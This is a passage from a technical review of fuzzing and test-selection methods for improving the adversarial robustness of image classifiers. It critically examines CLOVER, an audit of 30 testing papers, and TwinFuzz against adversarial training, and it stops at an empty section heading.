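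| CLEVER score, compared with the same three tools | DeepSensor gained 0.12 on average, almost three times as much |

In the comparison with PGD retraining, DeepSensor's tests lowered the success rate of all four attacks by more than 70 points.

The PGD arm is a very small version of adversarial training, with only 500 adversarial examples. Min-max training for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would use a million fresh PGD examples, 2,000 times as many. Jin and colleagues justify the comparison by citing PGD training's record as the one defence that reliably produces moderately robust networks, but that record doesn't cover training on 500 examples. They also report that retraining barely affected accuracy on ordinary images, which full PGD training usually lowers.

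The size of the improvement is hard to believe as well. The PGD attack in the evaluation could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, about ten times the usual limit, and by up to 0.5 on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack with a limit of 0.5 could turn every photograph plain grey. A drop of 70 points under such a limit suggests that the attack was far weaker than the limit allowed, or that the pixels were on another scale.

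The advantage against DeepFool may not reflect greater robustness. DeepFool normally needs a larger change to fool a more robust network, but it still succeeds. Jin and colleagues give a size limit for PGD but not for DeepFool. Without one, a lower success rate may only mean that DeepFool's search got stuck.

The experiment can show which 500 examples are more useful to a network that gets only 500, but this doesn't settle whether the tests add anything to adversarial training. Suppose a network has 20 weak spots, and 500 varied tests expose 15 of them while 500 PGD examples expose 10. The varied tests are then the better choice if the network gets only 500 examples. But adversarial training that repeats the PGD attack throughout might find and repair all 20 by itself, leaving nothing for the tests to add.

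### How context-aware fuzzing uses earlier tests

CLOVER, the context-aware fuzzer that Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses the small-budget question much more thoroughly. Its name for a good test is one with high contextual confidence (CC). To calculate this, the fuzzer makes k slightly altered copies of a failing test t and averages the probability that the network gives them for t's wrong label v:

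$$CC(t)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_v(t+\omega_i).$$

Each ωᵢ is a small random change, at most 0.01 per pixel in the experiments, and k is 20. If three copies get probabilities of 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, these average to a CC of 0.57. Another test with the same network output may have a CC of 0.82 because its neighbours fail more consistently. Wang, Wei and colleagues expect the second test to be more useful in retraining, since learning its correct label should also correct the network's predictions on nearby images.

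The fuzzer also reuses alterations that worked on similar seeds. Two seeds are "equivalent" if they have the same correct label and their best tests so far have the same wrong label, such as two cats that the network now takes for dogs. For each seed x, the search goes as follows:

1. It recalls Δₓ, the alteration that produced x's best test so far, and borrows Δᵧ, the best alteration of an equivalent seed y.
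2. It adds both to x, along with the gradient of the loss at x, and trims the result to stay within the limit ε.
3. It moves the image several steps along the gradient, much as PGD does, with steps that grow and then shrink.
4. If the network misclassifies the result, the fuzzer saves it. If its CC is also the highest so far for x, it becomes the new best test, and other seeds can borrow its alteration.

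Seeds that have yielded more improvements get more attempts in later rounds. The groups change during the search because a seed's best test may get a different wrong label.

To build a suite of fixed size, CLOVER takes the test with the highest CC from every seed, then the next best from every seed, until the suite is full. A ten-test suite built from eight seeds contains the best test from each seed and the two second-best tests with the highest CC. This spreads the tests over the seeds, while RobOT's selection rules spread them over the range of first-order loss.

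### Gains from suites of equal size

Wang, Wei and colleagues ran CLOVER, RobOT and ADAPT from the same 18,000 training images for 30 minutes to five hours. They selected 1,000 to 6,000 tests from each fuzzer's output and retrained the network for up to 40 epochs on these and the original training data. The table shows the gain in robust accuracy, in percentage points, after five hours of fuzzing.

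| Network | ADAPT, 1,000 tests | RobOT, 1,000 | CLOVER, 1,000 | ADAPT, 6,000 tests | RobOT, 6,000 | CLOVER, 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Fashion-MNIST) | 38.9 | 43.2 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 71.7 | 83.8 |
| LeNet-5 (SVHN) | 19.5 | 20.0 | 23.7 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 50.1 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 19.7 | 18.9 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-56 (CIFAR-100) | 15.1 | 16.6 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 31.6 | 63.0 |
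| Average | 23.3 | 24.7 | 40.3 | 41.8 | 46.9 | 69.5 |

CLOVER had the largest gain in all 64 combinations of network, suite size and fuzzing time. Its average gain was 48–100% larger than RobOT's and 67–129% larger than ADAPT's, depending on suite size and fuzzing time. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 of its tests produced a larger gain than 6,000 of RobOT's. Longer fuzzing helped only when the suite was large. When fuzzing time increased from 30 minutes to five hours, CLOVER's average gain from 6,000 tests rose from 60.8 to 69.5 points, but its gain from 1,000 tests fell slightly.

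These are good results for a fixed budget, and the retrained networks lost less than a point of ordinary accuracy. But Wang, Wei and colleagues measured robustness on a fixed set of FGSM and PGD examples for each dataset. They made these from separate test images, which avoids leakage, but did not generate them again for each retrained network. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were also mild. FGSM changed each pixel by 0.01, and PGD's ten steps could change it by at most 0.017 in total, about half the usual 0.031. The retrained CIFAR-10 network classified at least 81% of these examples correctly, close to its 88% on ordinary images, most likely because the attacks were weak and the examples were made before retraining.

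### What made CLOVER's tests better

Wang, Wei and colleagues also switched off parts of CLOVER to see which mattered. The table shows the gains averaged over all four networks and suite sizes after five hours of fuzzing.

| Version | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| CLOVER | 55.9 |
| Without alterations borrowed from other seeds | 51.3 |
| With first-order loss and RobOT's selection rule | 45.8 |
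| RobOT | 35.8 |
| CLOVER, but preferring tests with low CC | 34.7 |

Preferring high CC to low CC made a difference of 21 points, while borrowing alterations from other seeds added less than five points. Without this borrowing, CLOVER's search is close to an ordinary gradient attack.

An experiment with a ready-made pool of FGSM and PGD examples also supports selecting examples by CC. Wang, Wei and colleagues divided the pool into five bands by CC and retrained networks on 6,000 examples from a single band. The gain from the band with CC above 0.8 was larger than the gain from the band below 0.2, by 31 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 points on Fashion-MNIST. So when retraining uses few examples, a uniformly strong set can be very effective. This fits poorly with RobOT's argument for mixing strong and weak tests.

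CLOVER's test suites had more diverse seeds than RobOT's and ADAPT's suites of the same size, so they exposed the network to failures around many more images. Every CLOVER test came from a different seed, however large the suite, while RobOT's 6,000 tests for CIFAR-100 came from only 2,104 seeds and ADAPT's 6,000 from 672. ADAPT used so few partly because it spent up to 20 seconds on each CIFAR-100 seed and could get through only about 900 in five hours.

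PGD training also supplies one strong failing example for each of many training images in every epoch. An obvious control would have been 6,000 PGD examples from 6,000 seeds, made with the same ε as CLOVER's tests. The random selections from the FGSM and PGD pool come closest, but on CIFAR-10 their perturbations were much smaller than the 0.05 that CLOVER allowed. This difference matters because lowering CLOVER's limit from 0.05 to 0.01 reduced its gains by about half.

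### Other comparisons on a fixed budget

Later work is still mostly about which tests are best for retraining. *White-Box Test Input Generation for Enhancing Deep Neural Network Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents SUNTest, which, like DeepSensor, focuses on individual neurons. It identifies neurons that are active more often when the network is wrong than when it is right, then favours altered images that excite these neurons, differ from one another and cause new types of mistake. SUNTest found up to 80.9 more fault types than rival generators, and its average improvement in accuracy after retraining was up to 8.04% larger.

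*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) ranks existing adversarial examples instead of generating new ones. It sets aside a random 10% of each adversarial dataset for evaluation and retrains on the highest-ranked examples from the rest. Its ranking usually gave a larger improvement than the alternatives. As with CAGFuzz, the same generators produced both the retraining and the evaluation examples.

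*Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) compared retraining networks on PGD examples with retraining them on examples that violate rules about the concepts in an image. The rule-violating examples are meant to stop networks from relying on misleading shortcuts. Networks retrained on PGD examples did best on new PGD examples, though those retrained on one version of the rule-violating examples came close in most cases. On datasets with a built-in bias, that version improved the larger networks' performance on the original data more than PGD did. Retraining on different examples can therefore bring a benefit that a robustness test wouldn't measure.

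### CLOVER on adversarially trained networks

Wang, Wei and colleagues retrained only networks that had started with ordinary training, but they did fuzz four adversarially trained networks, two for CIFAR-10 and two for CIFAR-100. During that training, BIM examples replaced either half or all of the images in each batch. The table shows how many of 10,000 seeds yielded at least one failing test in five hours.

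| Network | Batch attacked in training | ADAPT | RobOT | CLOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Half | 1,062 | 484 | 5,550 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | All | 960 | 368 | 4,431 |
| ResNet-56 (CIFAR-100) | Half | 683 | 187 | 4,911 |
| ResNet-56 (CIFAR-100) | All | 599 | 134 | 4,245 |

CLOVER finds failures that remain after this kind of adversarial training. But Wang, Wei and colleagues did not retrain the networks on these failures, so it is unknown whether doing so would have added robustness. The seeds came from the test set, so retraining on these failures would have exposed the networks to the images meant for evaluation. Using training images as seeds would have avoided this problem, as it did in the experiments with ordinary networks. Wang, Wei and colleagues decided against it because adversarial training had already searched around each training image many times. If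 that search was thorough, a fuzzer may add little there.

They also tried a stronger network that others had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. RobOT and ADAPT found no failing tests in 24 hours, even with twice the limit on pixel changes, while CLOVER found more than 5,000 in five hours. Yet the best networks of this type had 82.9% accuracy on ordinary images and only 50.6% under PGD, so a gradient attack could find many failures. The limits on pixel changes may have differed, but for networks like this, PGD looks like a better test generator than RobOT or ADAPT.

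*A Contextual Robustness-Oriented Testing Framework for Deep Learning Models*, the doctoral thesis that includes CLOVER, presents Basil, a technique to help fuzzers that struggle with such smoothed-out networks. Basil builds information about promising alterations into the seeds before fuzzing starts. Compared with other ways of preparing seeds for networks trained with gradient regularisation, it increased the share of seeds that yielded failing tests by 27–54% and improved the tests' effect on robustness by 18–46%. These comparisons are only between ways of preparing seeds, so they too don't show whether the tests would do more for such a network than further adversarial training.

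## A 2023 audit of testing methods on adversarially trained models

Most networks that researchers retrained on generated tests had no prior defence. Ghamizi and colleagues measured how common this and other weaknesses were in 30 influential testing papers published in leading software engineering venues from 2018 to 2022. They then fine-tuned six CIFAR-10 networks, five of which had already had strong adversarial training. Their experiment therefore addresses much more directly whether testing adds robustness beyond adversarial training.

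### Ten hazards in 30 papers

Ghamizi and colleagues use "hazard" for a flaw in an experiment's design that can lead to a wrong conclusion. They looked for ten.

| Hazard | What the 30 papers did |
|---|---|
| Outdated models | 7 used models that were already outdated, and none used the best available |
| No robust models | 22 used only non-robust models, 2 used weakly defended ones, and 6 appeared before robust models were public |
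| No data augmentation in the original training | 12 used none or did not mention it, and 2 used basic kinds |
| Untuned training settings | 12 did not tune them or did not mention it |
| Unsuitable measures of success | 16 relied on misleading ones, such as the number of failing tests |
| Reused seeds | 7 of the 9 that retrained a model evaluated it on the seeds of the retraining tests |
| Weak evaluation | None used state-of-the-art attacks or benchmarks |
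| Extra training epochs | 7 of the 9 had no control for them |
| No data augmentation in retraining | 6 of the 9 used none |
| No adversarial training | None of the 8 papers to which this applied assessed its effect |

Ghamizi and colleagues give two inconsistent counts. They write that 22 papers evaluated robustness improvements only on non-robust models, but also that 21 of the 30 papers did not target robustness, which would leave at most nine that did. The second count probably refers to retraining for robustness, since 21 is also the number of papers that never retrained a model. Either way, none of the papers that retrained a model compared the results with adversarial training.

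Several of these hazards can produce a false gain in robustness. Without the right controls, researchers credit testing with gains that extra epochs, ordinary augmentation or adversarial training would have achieved. Reused seeds or a weak attack can also make a network look more robust than it is.

According to Ghamizi and colleagues, a fair evaluation compares the testing method with basic PGD training, and a better one also combines the two and tries more advanced forms of adversarial training. Researchers no longer need to train a robust network from scratch, because RobustBench, a public leaderboard, distributes robust models with their AutoAttack scores. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 of these models for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 per pixel.

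Not all work since the audit has tested robust models. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepHunter and three other generators on a pretrained LeNet-5, VGG16 and EfficientNetB3, which are standard image classifiers.

### Six networks and four kinds of measure

Ghamizi and colleagues took all six networks from RobustBench and named them after their source:

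- Standard is a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training.
- Engstrom is a ResNet-50 with adversarial training and common data augmentation.
- Carmon has the same design as Standard, but its adversarial training also used extra unlabelled images.
- Rebuffi is a much larger WideResNet-70-16, which had extra images, averaging of its weights during training, and an augmentation method that pastes patches of one image into another.
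- Gowal28 and Gowal70 are a WideResNet-28-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 whose adversarial training relied on augmentation with generated images.

The audit took its measures from six testing tools with public code: DeepXplore, ADAPT, DeepGini, RobOT, the surprise-based SADL, and DeepSearch. It tested each measure separately, without running the tools themselves. The measures were neuron coverage, the likelihood-based and distance-based versions of surprise (LSA and DSA), DeepGini's uncertainty score, and first-order loss (FOL), which shows how far an attack is from the highest loss it could reach.

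The evaluation used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, AutoAttack examples made from them with ε = 8/255, and 1,000 images with common corruptions such as blur or brightness changes.

### Which images the measures picked out

The first experiment tested whether each measure could identify images that a network gets wrong. Ghamizi and colleagues randomly split each evaluation set into 40 groups of 25 images. They calculated the Spearman correlation between a group's value on the measure and the network's accuracy on that group. This correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The table shows the correlations for AutoAttack images and leaves out Standard, which got every such image wrong.

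| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Neuron coverage | LSA | DSA | DeepGini | FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 49.25% | 0.927 | 0.906 | −0.936 | 0.967 | −0.14 |
| Carmon | 59.53% | 0.794 | 0.184 | −0.954 | 0.348 | 0.408 |
| Rebuffi | 66.56% | 0.928 | −0.963 | −0.938 | 0.862 | 0.474 |
| Gowal70 | 66.10% | 0.823 | −0.878 | −0.953 | 0.526 | 0.267 |
| Gowal28 | 63.38% | 0.792 | 0.277 | −0.959 | 0.858 | 0.271 |

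Ghamizi and colleagues count a strong negative correlation with accuracy as good. That is right for coverage, surprise and uncertainty, where a high value is supposed to indicate a likely mistake, but wrong for FOL. Under Wang, Chen and colleagues' definition, a low FOL means that the attack has nearly reached the highest loss available, so groups with low FOL should have low accuracy. A useful FOL would therefore correlate positively with accuracy.

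By that standard, FOL does a little better than the audit suggests. Four of its five correlations have the right sign, but none is strong. With 40 groups, a correlation has to be about 0.31 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only those for Carmon and Rebuffi are. Wang, Chen and colleagues found their strong correlation across whole networks, not across groups of images within one network.

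Neuron coverage correlated negatively with mistakes on all five networks, so a tester who picked the groups with higher coverage would have found fewer failures. The result also depends on the activation threshold. For Gowal28, the correlation was 0.792 with a threshold of 0.5 and −0.692 with a threshold of 0.25. The correlation for LSA was no more stable, ranging from 0.906 on one network to −0.963 on another.

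DSA's correlation of −0.95 with accuracy may be too strong to be credible. If a group's value is an average over randomly grouped images, it should correlate with the group's accuracy about as strongly as single-image values correlate with whether the network classifies each image correctly. DSA would then have to separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. DeepGini's positive correlations are also odd, since they imply that the networks were more accurate on images they were less certain about. The score may have been reversed. It seems safest not to rely on the exact values in this table.

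DSA appeared to be good at finding mistakes, but Ghamizi and colleagues left it out of their retraining experiment, so it is unclear whether retraining on its selections would have made a network more robust. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They compared 15 ways of selecting 50 to 200 inputs for retraining, including random selection, and evaluated the networks only on other inputs. Across 22 classification settings, DSA found more mistakes than any other method, about 105 in an average selection of 125, but retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average.

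Most of that poor average comes from Android malware, where DSA lost more than 20 points in two settings. But on a set of digits, half of them attacked, DSA gained 37.0 points and random selection gained 38.3. Zhang and colleagues used small, ordinarily trained networks, so the results do not carry over directly to robust ones. They do show that an input can expose a mistake without being especially useful for retraining.

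### Ordinary fine-tuning on selected images

In the retraining experiment, Ghamizi and colleagues trained each network for 40 more epochs. They kept half of the original training set and replaced the other half with the 10% of its images that a measure selected. They also trained three controls:

- The extra-epochs control used the full original training set.
- The PGD control used half of the training set and PGD examples made from the other half.
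- The augmentation control used half of the training set and altered versions of the other half, with the colour and shape changes of a method called AutoAugment.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Network | Before | Extra epochs | AutoAugment | PGD examples | Coverage | LSA | DeepGini | FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
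| Engstrom | 49.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 33.2 | 42.9 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 8.8 |
| Carmon | 59.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 | 16.0 | 57.2 | 45.7 | 40.4 | 15.3 |
| Rebuffi | 66.6 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 23.3 | 32.9 | 13.4 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Gowal70 | 66.1 | 68.0 | 42.3 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 3.8 |
| Gowal28 | 63.4 | 53.4 | 26.3 | 58.7 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 56.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of the robustness gained from adversarial training. After 40 epochs of fine-tuning on the original images, the Carmon model's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 59.5% to 6.6%, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose to 95.0%. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar pattern in pretrained networks adapted to new datasets. Fine-tuning improved both accuracy and robustness at first, but the networks later began to rely on predictive features that an attacker can easily change.

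Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on selected inputs makes a robust network less robust. This holds in nearly every case when the network is compared with itself before fine-tuning. The one clear exception is Gowal70 with coverage-based selection, which gained 1.8 points, but the control trained for extra epochs gained 1.9.

Coverage did surprisingly well against the extra-epochs control, though. It left four of the five robust networks more robust than the control did, by more than 50 points on Carmon. Ghamizi and colleagues don't discuss this result, which may have little to do with coverage. Half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images plus 10% of the other half makes 27,500, so the copies trained on selected images may have had fewer updates per epoch and moved less far from their robust starting point. However, Ghamizi and colleagues write that, because of data augmentation,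 all copies trained on the same amount of different data, which would narrow the gap. They did not include a control with a random 10%, which would have settled the question.

Among the fine-tuned copies of each network, one of the three controls was always the most accurate on unaltered images. On corrupted images, a control was always best or tied for best. Extra training and ordinary augmentation therefore explain the improvements on these two goals at least as well as the testing measures do.

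### Adversarial fine-tuning on selected images

Ghamizi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with adversarial training. They attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and trained on both the original and attacked versions. For the guided copies, they again used a measure to choose the seeds. This is the audit's most relevant comparison because the control is further adversarial training and the final test is a new AutoAttack run.

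| Network | Before | Adversarial fine-tuning | With AutoAugment | Coverage | LSA | DeepGini | FOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 36.6 | 33.1 | 23.8 | 7.0 | 20.1 | 9.8 |
| Engstrom | 49.3 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Carmon | 59.5 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 50.4 | 44.7 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Rebuffi | 66.6 | 54.5 | 49.2 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 44.0 | 48.8 |
| Gowal70 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 5.1 |
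| Gowal28 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 54.3 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

Adding PGD examples to ordinary fine-tuning raised the undefended network's accuracy under AutoAttack to only 3.1%, while adversarial fine-tuning raised it to 36.6%. No testing measure in either table came close to 36.6%.

On the five robust networks, guiding the choice of seeds made the result worse in 18 of 20 cases. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.7% after plain adversarial fine-tuning, 53.8% with coverage guidance, 53.2% with DeepGini, 48.1% with LSA and 41.8% with FOL. The FOL average includes a failed run on Gowal70, which classified only 11.3% of unaltered images correctly after training, about the same as guessing. That run is weak evidence about FOL, and without it FOL's average is 50.9%.

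Ghamizi and colleagues write that plain adversarial training always gave the best improvement, but their table has two exceptions. DeepGini on Gowal70 and LSA on Gowal28 beat the control by 1.4 and 1.7 points. These two networks finished only 0.1 and 0.5 points above their starting accuracy. With 1,000 images, the random choice of images can shift an accuracy of around 60% by about three points either way, so neither result is evidence of a real gain over the original network. The starting figures also seem to come from a different set of images. A percentage score on 1,000 images can have only one decimal place, but they report Carmon's starting accuracy as 59.53%, the same figure that RobustBench lists.

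Further adversarial training itself lowered the robustness of four of the five networks, by 12.1 points for Rebuffi and by less than two for the others. One likely reason is robust overfitting, in which a network keeps its accuracy on ordinary images but loses robustness as adversarial training goes on. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) finds that a substantial share of test images become vulnerable between the point when a network is most robust and the end of training, probably because the network memorises noise in its training images.

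The training data may also matter. Carmon, Rebuffi and the two Gowal networks had been trained on extra or generated images, but the fine-tuning used the original CIFAR-10 set. Engstrom, the only robust network whose robustness improved, had been trained without such extra data. Training on unaltered images alongside attacked ones could also have traded some robustness for ordinary accuracy, which rose on every robust network except Rebuffi.

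For a team that already has one of the four stronger networks, the best option in this table is to leave the network unchanged. A testing method has to beat both that option and the fine-tuned control, and none of these measures did so by more than chance could explain.

Corrupted images give a somewhat better picture of the testing measures. After adversarial fine-tuning, a testing measure had the highest accuracy on them for three of the six networks:

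| Network | Before | Adversarial fine-tuning | With AutoAugment | Best testing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi | 72.6% | 71.6% | 71.9% | 76.9% (coverage) |
| Gowal70 | 71.9% | 73.6% | 66.6% | 76.3% (DeepGini) |
| Gowal28 | 69.6% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.8% (LSA) |

Blur and brightness changes mostly lie outside PGD's perturbation set, so testing has the best chance of adding robustness there. Rebuffi's gain came with a loss of four points of robustness relative to plain adversarial fine-tuning and almost eight points of ordinary accuracy. Gowal70 with DeepGini lost very little and is the most favourable case in the audit. But it is one of 20 cases, picked after the results were known, and DeepGini lowered accuracy on corrupted images for Carmon and Rebuffi.

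### How a weaker attack changes the verdict

Ghamizi and colleagues also evaluated the adversarially fine-tuned networks with FGSM and PGD. After coverage-guided fine-tuning, the formerly undefended network classified 67.9% of inputs correctly under FGSM but 23.8% under AutoAttack, so a researcher who used only FGSM would have reported a fairly robust network.

After plain adversarial fine-tuning, the same network scored 85.0% under PGD but 68.9% under FGSM, even though PGD is the stronger attack and should lower accuracy at least as much. The PGD examples most likely came from an attack on the network before fine-tuning, which would make them much easier for the fine-tuned network to classify, as Mądry and colleagues' results showed.

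Coverage-guided fine-tuning raised the Carmon model's accuracy from 63.7% to 65.3% under PGD but lowered it from 59.5% to 50.4% under AutoAttack. The choice of attack could therefore mislead someone judging a testing method, because the same retraining looks like a small success under PGD and a large failure under AutoAttack.

### Selected seeds and generated tests

The audit's measures only chose seeds, which is its main limitation for the question of diversity. In the adversarial experiment, PGD made all the attacked images from those seeds, so none of the guided copies learned from DeepXplore's lighting changes, RobOT's intermediate images or any other generator's tests. The results are good evidence that adversarial training on seeds picked by these measures is no better than adversarial training on the whole dataset, but much weaker evidence about tests that alter images differently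 from PGD.

A measure can also work differently inside its own tool. DeepXplore uses coverage to decide how to change an image, so coverage may help that search even if it scores low as a way of choosing finished images. RobOT selects tests from across the range of FOL or from both ends. If the audit took the images with the highest FOL, it chose those on which the attack had made the least progress. Wang, Chen and colleagues never recommended such images as a complete training set.

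The number of attacked images may also have differed between the guided copies and the control. The audit's description could mean that the guided copies got PGD examples only for their selected seeds, about 2,500 images, while the control got them for the whole training set. If so, some of the control's advantage would come from having more attacked images. Selecting 2,500 seeds at random would have separated the effect of the measure from the effect of using fewer seeds.

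### Reused seeds

Ghamizi and colleagues also showed how large an error reusing seeds can cause. They repeated the guided adversarial fine-tuning for four of the networks, but evaluated each network on the same seeds its retraining examples came from. Each pair below gives accuracy under AutoAttack, first with reused seeds and then with separate ones.

| Network | Before | Coverage | LSA | DeepGini |
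|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 27.3% / 23.8% | 8.3% / 7.0% | 26.6% / 20.1% |
| Engstrom | 49.3% | 57.4% / 47.2% | 55.9% / 46.9% | 58.6% / 47.0% |
| Carmon | 59.5% | 62.7% / 50.4% | 54.7% / 44.7% | 67.8% / 51.0% |
| Gowal28 | 63.4% | 87.4% / 57.0% | 92.4% / 63.9% | 96.2% / 57.6% |

DeepGini appears to raise Gowal28's robust accuracy from 63.4% to 96.2% when the evaluation reuses seed images from training, but the same procedure lowers it to 57.6% on separate images. The network has become more resistant to attacks only around the images it trained on.

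On the three robust networks, reusing seeds produces an apparent improvement in eight of nine cases. With separate seeds, the only improvement is a half-point gain for LSA on Gowal28. The error from reusing seeds is 1.3 to 6.5 points on the undefended network and at least nine points in every case on the robust ones. A researcher who switched from ordinary networks to robust ones, as the audit recommends, but kept reusing seeds could therefore report a large gain over adversarial training when there was actually a loss.

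## TwinFuzz: fuzzing models that have already had adversarial training

Wang, Wei and colleagues point out that most fuzzing studies test only ordinarily trained networks. In *TWINFUZZ*, Dai, Mo and colleagues (2026) instead started with networks that had already had some adversarial training, then fine-tuned them on fuzzed tests. Evidence from this combination is needed to support the claim that testing adds robustness beyond adversarial training. They report large gains, with average accuracy rising from 48.1% to 66.3% under BIM and from 28.6% to 65.8% under DeepFool.

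Dai and colleagues distinguish robustness against the attack used to generate the training examples ("training-specific") from robustness against other or stronger attacks ("generalized"). They argue that adversarial training mainly gives training-specific robustness, because the network learns a solution suited to one particular attack. TwinFuzz is meant to improve both kinds.

### From attack examples to fuzzed tests

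TwinFuzz uses two networks that do the same task. The resistant network has had adversarial training and is the one the tester wants to improve. The vulnerable network is a more error-prone baseline. The process has five steps:

1. An ordinary attack, such as BIM, produces adversarial examples to serve as seeds.
2. Both networks classify each example. TwinFuzz keeps the example if they give it the same label and discards it otherwise.
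3. A filter compares the remaining examples with the original images and discards those that look too different.
4. The fuzzer moves each seed along the gradient of a score, with a random step size for variety. Each seed gets a limited number of alterations before the next one has its turn, and the fuzzer goes round the queue again when it reaches the end.
5. The resistant network trains further on the tests that the fuzzer has collected.

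Step 2 is the opposite of DeepXplore's rule, which looks for disagreement between networks. Suppose an attack has altered a picture of a cat and the vulnerable network now calls it a dog. If the resistant network still answers "cat", the example has nothing to teach it. If it also answers "dog", the example has exposed a mistake. Dai and colleagues call this check agreement mining, and it needs no correct labels. (The rest of the process does, since both the fuzzer's score and the fine-tuning use the label of the original image.)

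TwinFuzz also infers that an input on which both networks agree is probably near the decision boundary, where the resistant network is unsure, but this doesn't follow from their agreement. Two networks can confidently agree on a wrong answer, and an example that fools both may well lie further past the boundary than one that fools only the weaker network. If the attack failed, both networks may also be right. Checking for agreement is easier to defend as a way of finding examples that still fool the resistant network. Adversarial training doesn't need this check, because it attacks the current network directly.

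The filter in step 3 uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which multiplies three comparisons between the altered image X′ and the original X:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(X,X') = l(X,X')^{\gamma_l}\; c(X,X')^{\gamma_c}\; s(X,X')^{\gamma_s}.$$

Here l compares brightness, c contrast and s structure, and the exponents set how much each one counts. With equal exponents of 1 and comparisons of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the similarity is 0.84. Filtering seeds by similarity is a sensible safeguard for the label assumption, because a heavily distorted image of a cat may no longer be recognizable as one. But TwinFuzz applies the filter before the fuzzer alters the seeds further, and Dai and colleagues give neither the filter's threshold nor the value of ε, the limit on those later alterations.

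### The information-bottleneck score

The fuzzer tries to maximise

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{FOL}(X) + L_{IB}(\theta;X,Y).$$

The first-order loss (FOL) is RobOT's short L2 formula, ε times the length of the gradient. The formula lacks a term needed to test whether an attack has converged. But TwinFuzz uses it to find inputs where a small change has a large effect, which the length of the gradient measures reasonably well.

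The other part comes from the information-bottleneck theory of learning. In this theory, a network turns an input X into an internal representation Z, from which it predicts the label Y. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much Z reveals about the input, and I(Y;Z) how much it reveals about the label. A good representation keeps what it needs for the label and forgets other details, so training should make this quantity small:

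$$L_{IB} = \beta\, I(X;Z) - I(Y;Z).$$

The weight β sets how much forgetting matters. Dai and colleagues look for inputs that make the quantity large rather than small, hoping to find where the network generalises badly.

Neither kind of mutual information is easy to calculate, so they look for a lower bound. The network computes its prediction Ŷ from Z, which means that Ŷ cannot reveal more about the input than Z does:

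$$I(X;Z) \ge I(X;\hat Y) = H(\hat Y) - H(\hat Y\mid X) = H(\hat Y).$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The last step holds because a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so H(Ŷ|X) is zero. This part of the argument is correct.

For I(Y;Z), they substitute the cross-entropy loss L_CE and conclude that L_IB ≥ βH(Ŷ) + L_CE. But cross-entropy is low when Z predicts the label well, which is exactly when I(Y;Z) is high, so it is a poor stand-in. (Substituting it literally would also put a minus sign in front of L_CE.) The correct relation is

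$$-I(Y;Z) = H(Y\mid Z) - H(Y) \le L_{CE} - H(Y),$$

because the average cross-entropy is never smaller than H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known. Entropy therefore bounds its term from below, while cross-entropy bounds the other term from above. Their sum is not a bound in either direction.

A dataset of two equally likely images, one from each class, gives a counterexample. Suppose Z identifies the image perfectly and the network gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms and β = 1, I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) are both 0.69, so L_IB is zero, but the supposed lower bound is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80.

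Applying the formula to one image at a time is also a problem, because H(Ŷ) describes how predictions vary over a whole dataset. The fuzzer presumably uses the entropy of the network's output probabilities for a single image. That entropy measures uncertainty about the prediction given the input, which the derivation set to zero.

The score can still work as a heuristic. It favours images that the network is unsure about or gets badly wrong. The table shows how the score varies for one image with two possible classes and β = 1.

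| Probability of the correct label | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.430 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 2.303 | 2.628 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 4.605 | 4.661 |

Entropy is highest at the decision boundary, but the sum of the loss and the weighted entropy keeps rising as the network becomes more confidently wrong. With two classes, the entropy term can hold the search near the boundary only if its weight, β, is above about 3.6, and Dai and colleagues do not report β. With a smaller β, this part of the score mostly increases the loss, as PGD does. TwinFuzz's tests may still vary more in loss and steepness than PGD's examples, but the fuzzer changes pixels along a gradient and adds no rotations or blurs.

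### Accuracy after fine-tuning

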